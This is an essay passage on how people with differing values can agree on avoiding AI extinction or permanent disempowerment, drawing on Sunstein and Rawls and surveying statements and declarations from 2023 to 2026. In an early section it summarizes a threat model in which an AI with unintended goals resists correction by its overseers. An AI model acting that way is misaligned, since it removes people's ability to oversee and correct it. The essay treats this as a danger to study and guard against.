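# Incompletely theorized agreement on avoiding AI catastrophe

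## What it means to agree without sharing reasons

An incompletely theorized agreement is one whose parties leave open the deeper reasons for it, what it requires in particular cases, or both. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how judges who disagree about basic values still decide cases together. A few years earlier, the philosopher John Rawls had described a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which parties agree on a moral norm and each affirms it on moral grounds drawn from its own outlook. Both ideas bear on the hope that people who disagree about why human life matters can still agree on a norm, here called the shared aim, that advanced AI must not wipe out humanity or leave it permanently without power over its future.

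In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories.

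Their reasons differ widely. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes some of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that adequate safety precautions should be required because the developers themselves see a significant chance that the technology will cause human extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights, dignity and justice. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating such machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies want to "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and he did not mention extinction.

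Gordon-Levitt's comment also shows how little the parties to such an agreement can have in common. He took "superintelligence" to be the companies' word for the products he dislikes, which is quite different from the definition in the press release. Rules on advertising and children's software might satisfy him but would not address Russell's concerns. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, would have written a different text but backed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Thezvi counted 32,214 signatures at the time, and the Future of Life Institute's own count later reached 134,015. These counts show that many people will endorse the sentence, but they are little evidence of what each signatory would give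 up for it.

### What extinction and permanent disempowerment mean

Human extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but have irreversibly lost the ability to steer their collective future. They might have food, shelter and entertainment, but they could not change who or what runs the world by voting, striking or revolting. Because the loss must be irreversible, the definition excludes a dictatorship that a later generation overthrows, as well as a decade in which people hand too many decisions to software and then take them back.

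*The Problem*, an essay on an online forum, begins with the claim that human ability is no ceiling for machines. Developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line; the goals come out of training and may differ from what anyone intended. If a system had the wrong goals and planned better than its overseers, it would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, because correction would get in the way of those goals. *The Problem* therefore describes building such a system as lethally dangerous. The essay also quotes Hinton, who said he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, and who in April 2024 put the existential threat at more than 50%. Nobody has measured the risk, and when one expert's figures are this far apart, it is safest to treat them as judgements.

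*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns of geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors as well as misaligned goals. People can therefore share the aim of avoiding catastrophe while fearing different routes to it. They can also share that aim while thinking catastrophe quite unlikely, just as a householder can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

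### Sunstein's three kinds of agreement

Sunstein considers a subject completely theorized when a person accepts both a general theory and the series of steps connecting it to a concrete conclusion. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his 1994 Harvard lectures, he observed that hardly anyone does this. He distinguished three ways people agree without a complete theory, according to the level at which they agree.

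People may agree on a **general principle** and disagree about what follows from it. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong may disagree about abortion, and people who favour racial equality may disagree about affirmative action. Such agreement helped make new constitutions possible in Eastern Europe, because the drafters could accept abstract provisions and dispute their meaning later. American legislators have created large regulatory agencies in the same way. They agreed that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable", or provide "a margin of safety", and left people who had not made the agreement to decide what those terms meant.

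People can agree on a **mid-level principle** while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. They may agree that government must not discriminate by race without sharing a theory of equality or agreeing on whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe. Similarly, many people accept the rule from American free-speech law that government may restrict speech only if it can show a clear and present danger. Some accept it because free speech has good consequences, others because free speech respects persons, and they may disagree about whether the rule protects a given speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

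Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular outcome, together with a low-level reason for it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they believe in obligations to nature as such. Others care about ecological stability, or think that an obscure species may one day yield a medicine. All of them can support the same law. People can likewise agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to a defendant named Jones, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein treats "low-level" as a relative term, like "big" or "old", and offers no procedure for deciding which reasons count as low-level.

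Sunstein bases his case for agreeing on outcomes on how courts work. Judges sit in groups, have many cases and little time, and must go on living with colleagues and fellow citizens whose deepest commitments they do not share. Leaving those commitments alone when the case does not depend on them is a form of respect. So judges should stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case and move higher only if they have to. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes the same habit among participants in a legal system, who move to something more particular when they disagree on an abstraction.

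The shared aim of avoiding AI catastrophe does not fit this favoured pattern, because it does not decide any particular case and nobody wins or loses when a party accepts it. Among people who already share a moral theory, it works as a general principle with disputed applications. Among people who disagree about why human life matters, it is better understood as a mid-level principle, since they disagree about both the reasons for it and how to apply it.

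The dispute over applications is already visible. On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Future of Life Institute event in Washington. Both want people to keep control of AI and distrust the executives who build it. But Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. It is hard to negotiate a joint pause with a government while cutting off every exchange with it. Bannon also demanded that American laboratories send their Chinese researchers home, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, but Bannon told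 the same audience that the remedy had to be executive action, not legislation, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

Sunstein's arguments for agreeing on outcomes therefore do not carry over to the shared aim as it stands. A judge who joins a ruling knows what she has agreed to, but a person who agrees that AI must not end or disempower humanity has left nearly all of that undecided. The epigraph to Sunstein's lecture, John Stuart Mill's remark that people find it easier to agree on intermediate principles than on first ones, does carry over. The aim may therefore be a good one to agree on, even if it settles little.

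Measures, the specific actions or rules that parties adopt to serve the aim, come closer to what Sunstein had in mind. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which Bannon signed alongside labour unions, progressive groups and faith organizations, includes the general principle of keeping humans in charge. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reported that the declaration also includes a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, either of which a court could apply. The declaration's prohibition on superintelligence falls between a general principle and a specific rule. It specifies what is forbidden, but the conditions for lifting it, broad scientific consensus and strong public support, are about as open to interpretation as "a margin of safety".

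### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Sunstein asked how people can act together when they disagree, and Rawls asked what would keep them doing so after the balance of power between them shifted.

Rawls (1987) argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that free people will always hold opposed views about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only an oppressive state could bring them all to a single doctrine. To unite a democracy without such oppression, he proposed a "political conception of justice", a set of principles for society's main institutions that does not depend on any one religion or philosophy. Citizens would reach these principles from different premises, much as mathematicians can reach the same theorem by different proofs.

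Rawls illustrated this with a model case of three views. The first is a religious view whose account of faith leads to toleration and the basic liberties. The second is a comprehensive liberal philosophy, such as Kant's or Mill's, which supports the same liberties on the basis of autonomy or individuality. The third rests on no wider doctrine. Its holders think that the political values in the conception normally outweigh whatever stands against them. Holders of all three views affirm the principles on moral grounds, and none has to accept the others' premises as true.

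He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps only while the balance of power and interests makes keeping it worthwhile. An example is a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators draft the terms so that neither side gains by breaking them, and each side complies out of national interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for keeping its word. Both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

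To tell the two apart, Rawls asked whether a party would still support the norm if its side became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants fail this stability test. Both believed a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either side would have dropped toleration once it was strong enough. The three views in the model case pass, because each supports the principles for their own sake.

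The test gives a mixed result for AI. If a government favours a halt to advanced AI because its own companies are behind, and loses interest once they take the lead, its support was a modus vivendi all along. But extinction, unlike religious persecution, kills the strong along with the weak, so a dominant power that believes in the danger still has a selfish reason to avoid it. That reason is weaker for disempowerment, since the leading party may expect to stay in charge. Being ahead may also lead a party to persuade itself that it, unlike its rivals, can control what it builds.

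Rawls would not have been content with an agreement based on self-interest alone, which he held to be fragile because it depends on circumstances that happen to align people's interests. He contrasted his idea with that of Thomas Hobbes, who in an age of religious and civil strife appealed to the one motive he thought everyone shared, the fear of death. Much public argument about AI extinction appeals to the same fear. That is a sensible way to gather support quickly, but people may withdraw their support when they are no longer afraid.

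Agreement on moral grounds can also be unstable. Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, objected that an overlapping consensus cannot be as stable as Rawls claimed. Citizens usually hold some parts of their own doctrine more firmly than the shared principles. If their circumstances or the distribution of power change, those parts may conflict with the principles, and citizens may conclude that morality requires them to withdraw. Rawls conceded that this could happen but thought it unlikely. The objection is serious for the shared aim because a party can sincerely believe that human extinction would be terrible and believe still more firmly in something else, such as national independence, the relief of suffering or obedience to God. The stability test should therefore check whether a party holds any belief that would override the aim, and when it would do so.

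| | What the parties agree on | On what grounds | What keeps it stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorized agreement | A general principle, a mid-level principle, or a particular outcome with a low-level reason | Whatever grounds each party has, moral or prudential, worked out or not | Nobody has to give up or defend a deep commitment in order to take part |
| Overlapping consensus | A moral norm; for Rawls, principles of justice for a democracy's main institutions | Moral grounds from each party's own outlook | Each party supports the norm for its own sake, whoever holds power |
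| Modus vivendi | The terms of a truce or treaty | Self-interest or group interest | A balance of power and interests that makes a breach unattractive |

An agreement can belong in more than one row because "incompletely theorized" refers to how much the parties leave open, while "overlapping consensus" and "modus vivendi" refer to why they comply. If two traditions both condemn human extinction on moral grounds but have not settled what to do about it, their overlapping consensus is also incompletely theorized. If two rival powers sign a vague treaty out of fear, they have an incompletely theorized modus vivendi.

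Sunstein was mostly interested in how people who disagree on general principles can agree on individual cases. He thought Rawls was more interested in the reverse case, in which people at odds over specific questions still share an abstract principle and can base their politics on it. In this respect, the shared aim of avoiding AI catastrophe is closer to Rawls's idea.

### From one democracy to the whole world

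Rawls was writing about the citizens of a single constitutional democracy. He assumed that three centuries of democratic thought and practice had given them certain ideas in common, such as that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal persons. In a footnote, he left relations between states for later, adding only that a world state would either be an oppressive autocracy or suffer recurring civil war, and that one should look for principles to govern a confederation.

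Rawls's proposal is less plausible when the agreement has to cover the world. Americans, Iranians and Chinese do not share a public political culture from which to draw ideas. They also have no common courts or legislature, and they lack the shared rules of evidence that Rawls thought any working agreement needs. Many of the parties that matter most are governments, and his example of a modus vivendi was a treaty between governments.

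An agreement on avoiding AI catastrophe may also need broader support than Rawls's overlapping consensus. Rawls asked for the willing support of a substantial majority of politically active citizens, and a democracy can tolerate a minority that does not agree because the law binds that minority too. No such law binds every laboratory and army on earth. If a single developer or state could cause the catastrophe alone, the consent of nearly everyone is not enough, and the parties need some way to constrain those who refuse, which an overlapping consensus does not provide.

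The shared aim, however, only rules out two outcomes, whereas a conception of justice has to order liberties, opportunities and institutions over generations. Affirming the aim does not require accepting democracy, toleration or equality, so traditions that would reject Rawls's principles can still affirm it. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about each tradition.

### How the ideas came into the AI debate

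*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) is the fullest proposal to use Sunstein's idea for AI policy. It addresses a dispute between researchers working on "near-term" problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those working on "long-term" dangers from much more capable systems. The two groups disagreed about, among other things, how much uncertainty justifies action and whether policy made today could still matter for future systems. Stix and Maas suggested that they set these questions aside and cooperate where they want the same things.

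They gave two conditions for this. The disagreement must look intractable, at least in the time available, and there must be an urgent need to deal with a shared practical problem. One of their examples is caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. A near-term researcher may want such caution because of crime and misinformation, while a long-term researcher may want it because open publication could one day spread far more dangerous systems. Another example is regulation of tools that let authorities shape what citizens perceive and believe. Near-term researchers see these tools as a threat to privacy and autonomy now, while long-term researchers fear "value lock-in", in which one generation fixes its values on the entire future, which is close to permanent disempowerment.

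Their evidence that unity helps is suggestive at best. They recall a public feud in nanotechnology in 2003 that may have weakened that field's influence on policy. They contrast it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on common standards for recombinant DNA, and with the scientists whose united opposition to missile defences prepared the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Three chosen cases cannot show that unity caused these outcomes, but they do show that experts with different outlooks have united before and still got results.

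Stix and Maas acknowledged that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle. Since the parties never examined where their views diverge, they may not see which future question will divide them. The agreement is also a stopgap, and a community that settles early on one policy may cut short the conversation that would have led everyone to a better one. Stix and Maas warned against principles too vague to guide action, and admitted that their proposal presupposes urgency, which others might dispute.

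The shared aim meets the condition of intractability more clearly than that of urgency. The dispute over why human life matters is about as intractable as any, but people disagree about whether the danger is urgent. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, called for a slowdown to keep the technology under human control, and President Trump answered that talk of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as WKAR reported. The parties also differ from those in the 2021 proposal, which were two research camps that already wanted responsible AI policy and argued mainly about evidence and timing. An agreement on the shared aim has to hold between people who may disagree about God, the moral standing of future generations and whether humanity deserves special concern.

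Three other works brought the question of plural values into AI ethics at about the same time. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, looked at East Asia's relations with Europe and North America. They attributed mistrust between these regions more to misunderstanding than to fundamental disagreement, and argued that people can sometimes settle practical questions while their abstract values still differ. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked whose values AI systems should follow, and considered an overlapping consensus around human rights as one possible answer. Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, warned that bad actors can appeal to local culture to brush ethical demands aside, but also argued that those who would base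 AI governance on human rights had not taken cultural difference seriously enough. His warning about bad actors matters for anyone who wants to assemble an agreement tradition by tradition, because a government that claims to speak for a tradition may represent only its own interests.

More recent work applies the ideas to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) proposes Sunstein's picture of law as a model for aligning AI with a plural society. In that picture, people accept certain decisions for differing reasons, treat them as fixed points, and extend them to new cases by analogy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on the same account, in which people reach incompletely theorized agreements by analogy and those agreements supply the content of the law. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) starts from the later Rawls and the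 philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, and argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation and that AI assistants should not smooth them over. This is in some tension with Sunstein's reticence, but parties can leave their reasons unreconciled without hiding them, as the signatories of the superintelligence statement did when they published theirs side by side.

Few of these works are about catastrophe. Stix and Maas come close, since they list threats to the long-term survival of societies among one camp's concerns, but they chose policies that people indifferent to such threats would also want. The 2020 papers are about ethical standards and fair principles for AI, and the later ones are about how a system should reason among people who disagree. Scher and colleagues address extinction directly, with a draft international agreement that would halt dangerous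 advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. Rawls's point about treaties applies to this agreement, because a government that joined only because it was behind would have a motive to leave once it caught up.

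## Choosing how general the agreement should be

Anyone drafting an agreement to avoid AI catastrophe has to decide early whether to seek agreement on an aim, a rule or a single measure. An aim names an outcome that the parties want to avoid. A rule covers a class of actions, such as releasing powerful systems. A single measure forbids or requires one thing, ideally one that an outsider can check. Narrower wording gives people more guidance but usually attracts fewer signatories. The parties to a narrow agreement have most of their arguments before they sign, while those who sign a broad one argue later, when a decision is pressing and each side can accuse the other of going back on its word.

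Five texts from 2023 to 2026 give some idea of how this works in practice.

### Two broad texts from 2023

The earliest is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble was more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*, they also included the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta.

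The sentence leaves open who should act and what they should give up. One company head can read it as a reason to stop, and another as a reason to build the technology before a less careful rival does. It also mentions only extinction, so it doesn't cover a future in which humans survive but have no power. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to discuss and to create common knowledge, meaning that people who share a worry also know that others share it. A sentence can do both without proposing a policy.

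Governments produced a longer text that November at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". It also gives the developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourages "context-appropriate transparency" about how they plan to monitor dangerous capabilities. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it, including the United States and China, according to *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the result a "landmark agreement". But the declaration doesn't require this transparency or specify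 how much is appropriate in which context.

The next day a smaller group backed a narrower text on testing AI systems. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and a number of companies, but not China. This fits the expected pattern, but a host chooses who attends each session, so China's absence does not prove that it refused the text.

Meta is on that list, although it stayed out of the extinction statement six months earlier. A company backing a summit text is not quite the same as an executive signing a letter, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A firm can support safety testing because it worries about crime, defective products or its own reputation, whereas signing the extinction statement means endorsing the fear of extinction in particular. A text can therefore gain signatories by becoming more specific about what to do,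 provided it also drops a disputed reason for doing it.

### A narrow promise about nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest of the five texts to a single measure. Only two parties had to agree, and neither had to accept a theory about runaway AI. A general who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd still has ordinary military reasons not to let software launch missiles.

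Even this leaves room for dispute. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* quotes a comment by Tristan Harris, a technology critic who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, saying that Xi personally asked for the agreement. Harris described it as an agreement to use no AI in either country's nuclear command and control systems. That would be a much bigger promise. It would forbid a program that sifts radar data and warns of an incoming attack, which the presidents' version allows because a person still makes the decision. Neither version provides a way for one country to check what the other has installed, and neither binds Russia or any other nuclear power.

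### A prohibition with an exit

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and strong public support for going ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described its signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (O'Brien 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*); and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI (Futurism, *Steves Unite*).

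Several signatories explained why they had signed. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, warned that people would miss AI's benefits if they did not account for its risks. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Harris argued that neither America nor China wins by building something it cannot control. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems incapable of harming people, so that humanity could "safely advance toward superintelligence".

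Bengio and Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who called the creation of such machines immoral, want the same prohibition for now, but their reasons conflict. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public approved, Bengio would have what he asked for, while Moore would have no reason to stop thinking that creating it was immoral. The conditions for lifting the prohibition postpone this disagreement but don't settle it.

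Readers also disagreed about what the statement asked for. Stuart Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although it calls for a "prohibition". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Thezvi, who also signed, read it as applying only to work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. He pointed out that the statement's loudest critics mostly think superintelligence is years away, in which case a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect AI development before then.

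The policy analyst Dean Ball made a more searching criticism, which thezvi's post sets out along with the replies. Ball argued that any version of the prohibition that spelled out how it would work "would not feel nice to sign", and he feared the global body that might have to enforce it. He also objected to the condition that the ban would last until someone had proved the technology safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a plain statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had supposed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball. Thezvi doubted that Ball would really have kept quiet, but drafters who add a concession to win over moderates should at least ask some of them whether they want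 it.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that a demand can come before its definitions, but somebody still has to write them, and Ball is more convincing about how hard that will be. A factory inspector can check a child's age on a birth certificate, but there is no equivalent check for an AI system that nobody has built yet.

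### A long list of demands

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 clauses under five headings. Some state aims, such as "Humanity must remain in control" or that AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". The second of these is close to the part of the shared aim about permanent disempowerment. Other clauses are much more specific. Developers would have to test before release whether chatbots make users more suicidal, and powerful systems would need an off-switch.

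The endorsers are remarkably varied, even though more specific wording would be expected to drive people away. They include Bannon, Beck, Rice, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, as well as the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the National Association of Evangelicals, a Catholic priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, and several rabbis.

One explanation is that a long list can include something for each group. Unions get a clause on sharing AI's economic benefits, churches get one on protecting faith communities, and parents get several on children. Each group can tolerate the clauses it cares less about. Another explanation is that endorsement did not commit anyone to very much. In the January 2026 version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the signatories "agree with the spirit of" the principles. The web version drops those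 words, but one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition still need elaboration. Bannon's endorsement therefore does not show that he supports any particular clause.

The number of names is no better a guide, because the endorsers range from a Nobel laureate in economics to a boy who gives his age as twelve and says he is worried about "our depressing future as a species", and some names appear more than once. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, confirmed the signatories of its 2023 statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

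The declaration also does not rank its demands. A government that slowed AI development to preserve human control might also delay the prosperity that another clause says everyone should share. Endorsers who care most about one of these clauses have not agreed to put the other first.

### Taking the shared aim down three levels

Suppose a drafter starts with the shared aim and asks the same people to accept something narrower each time.

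- **Aim:** AI must not wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it.
- **Rule:** No developer may train or release a highly capable system until an independent body has found that people can control it.
- **Verifiable prohibition:** No developer may use more than a fixed amount of computation to train a system, and inspectors may check the chips and electricity records of large data centres.

The third level could have been a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. The Pro-Human declaration opposes designs that allow systems to "autonomously self-improve", and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), made on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, called on governments to halt recursive self-improvement. But programmers already use AI to write code for new AI systems, so an inspector would have to decide when assistance had become autonomy,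 whereas a limit on computation can be stated as a number.

A numerical limit is only a proxy for danger, so developers may find a more efficient way to train an equally dangerous system while staying under it. Specific limits also become outdated. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the major companies did so, and thezvi complains that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about more advanced systems.

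The table gives a guess at who would stay and who would leave.

| | Aim | Rule | Verifiable prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners against superintelligence | Sign | Sign | Sign, though some want a lower limit |
| Heads of leading AI developers | Sign | Split, with more support for testing than for licences | Leave, unless the limit binds their rivals |
| Governments without a leading AI company | Sign | Mostly sign | Mostly sign, with some worried about their own future industry |
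| The Trump administration | Doubtful | Leave if the independent body is international | Leave |
| The Chinese government | Probably sign | Sign only if it trusts the independent body | Leave, unless America admits inspectors too |
| Unions, churches and parents' groups | Sign | Sign | Many lose interest |
| People who think building superintelligence is wrong in itself | Sign | Leave, because the rule permits it once it is controllable | Sign, if the limit has no expiry date |

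Some of these guesses are better supported than others. In 2023 Altman and Amodei signed the part of the aim that concerns extinction. According to Aguirre, they asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for common standards for testing models, which is a weaker measure than requiring permission to train them. In the same week 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

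O'Brien reported that Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers about the 2025 prohibition but did not expect them to sign. Tegmark thought they were stuck in a race and felt unable to let a competitor overtake them. If he is right, a company that refuses to stop alone might still accept a limit that stops everyone, so the drafter should ask each company about both.

The last two rows suggest that narrowing a text may win back some people as well as lose others. A chatbot can harm a child while using far less computation than any limit aimed at superintelligence, so a parents' group may feel that the third level doesn't address its concerns. People who object on principle leave at the second level but may come back at the third. Separate documents could avoid losing either group altogether. Britain took this approach at the 2023 summit, keeping the broad declaration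 apart from the narrower text on testing so that a country could stay out of the second and still support the first.

### Do vague principles do harm?

Stix and Maas warned against stopping at the aim, or at a rule so loose that nobody objects, as a drafter who fears losing signatories might. Their example of a useful agreement is one on a certification scheme for AI products that lists the safety tests a product must pass. Their example of a bad one is that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They called an agreement that gets stuck at such mid-level principles a worst-of-both-worlds scenario, because the parties get no policy and, having officially agreed, become less able to discuss their disagreements openly.

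They had evidence for this in the many codes of AI ethics that companies and governments had issued. The codes had begun to resemble one another, but critics found them hard to apply and thought the similar wording hid disputes about what it meant. Stix and Maas proposed tying every agreement closely to concrete policies. They also hoped for policies that would stay useful if AI advanced further, without assuming that it would. The 2023 pause letter fell well short of this because it was tied to a single model.

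The shared aim is open to the same objection, since it is also a mid-level principle for people who disagree about why human life matters. The best answer comes from Sunstein's point that a constitution's drafters can accept abstract provisions and leave disputes over their meaning for later. If they had to settle the hard cases first, they would have no constitution. They also cannot foresee most of those cases, so it makes sense to leave them to people who will know the facts. Stix and Maas say that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

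People can also use an abstract principle to hold others to account before anyone defines it. A government that promises free speech and then closes a newspaper has to explain itself, and critics can compare the explanation with the promise. Likewise, a developer that had publicly accepted the shared aim would owe an explanation if it trained a system it did not know how to control.

But courts and legislatures interpret the abstractions in a constitution, just as agencies decided what was "reasonable" under the American regulatory laws that Sunstein described. The shared aim has no such institutions to interpret it. A constitution can also survive decades of bad rulings on free speech until a later court overturns them, whereas extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Sunstein's argument therefore justifies an abstract aim if the agreement also specifies who will turn it into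 measures, and by when. Otherwise, the warning from Stix and Maas still applies.

Experience since 2023 partly supports both sides. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the 2025 statement by arguing that people can first establish that they care about a danger and then work out plans. To some extent this has happened. The one-sentence statement of 2023 did not close down discussion, and Bengio later signed both the 2025 prohibition and the 33 clauses of 2026. It is less clear that the broad wording brought the developers any closer to accepting a specific rule. Thezvi suggested asking everyone who signed in 2023 to reaffirm the sentence. This would be an easy way to test whether the agreement still exists.

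### Signs that a draft is too vague

The clearest sign that an agreement is too general is that people on opposite sides of a decision both cite it. If a company's board is deciding whether to train a much larger system, one director might quote the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI as a reason to stop, and another might quote it as a reason to build the system before a reckless competitor does. Both would be quoting it fairly, so it could not help the board decide.

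Before anyone signs, a drafter can check whether the parties agree on more than the wording by asking each one separately to describe an act that would break the agreement. If the answers have nothing in common, the parties agree on little besides the words. It is worse if nobody can think of such an act. The drafter should also look for adjectives that require a judgement when the agreement doesn't specify who makes it, such as "responsible", "context-appropriate" or the "broad" in "broad scientific consensus".

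Notes that signatories attach to their names are also useful. Russell's note that a prohibition is not a ban, and the Project Liberty Institute's note that provisions on liability need elaboration, show where disputes will arise. If a company building the most powerful systems signs at once without asking for any changes, the drafter should find out whether the agreement would require it to alter any of its plans.

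## Checking the reasons that secular moral theories can give

Signatories' reasons for signing largely determine what they would give up to honour the shared aim. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think human extinction would be a catastrophe but agree much less about why. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference is that other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

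### How to check a theory

The drafter tries to derive the shared aim from premises that a theory's holders already accept, and writes down any factual assumptions the derivation needs. The drafter then records how much the holders would sacrifice for the aim, whether their reason for it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and when they would make an exception.

Suppose three siblings agree never to sell the family home. The first agrees because their mother lives there, the second because the house is gaining value, and the third because their great-grandfather built it. They all mean it, but the first may want to sell once their mother dies, and the second will want to when prices start to fall. Anyone relying on their promise would benefit from knowing this in advance.

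Most non-religious reasons people give for protecting humanity resemble one of the theories below. Few people hold any of these theories in a pure form, but it is easier to see what a reason supports when we consider it alone.

### The total view and longtermism

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who might never be born. Deriving the shared aim from this view requires two factual assumptions: that the future could contain an enormous number of people, and that their lives would be good on the whole. If N more people would have lived, with an average well-being of w, extinction loses N × w in addition to harming people already alive.

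N could be very large. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) cites estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10²³ or even 10³⁸ people could come to exist. On the lower estimate, if a measure reduces the risk of extinction by one chance in a trillion, the expected gain is 10²³ × 10⁻¹², or 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive. Someone who consistently holds the total view would therefore accept almost any sacrifice to make extinction slightly less likely.

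Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many of them rely on this argument, but Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that some care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist. A drafter should therefore not assume that every longtermist holds the total view.

The assumption that future lives will be good is the weakest part of the derivation. Derek Parfit, who did more than anyone to establish this field, leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth having, but he wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good, which, as Mogensen observes, is well short of saying that they will. Someone who expects more misery than happiness, perhaps because of how people treat animals, can accept the total view and conclude that extinction would be an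 improvement.

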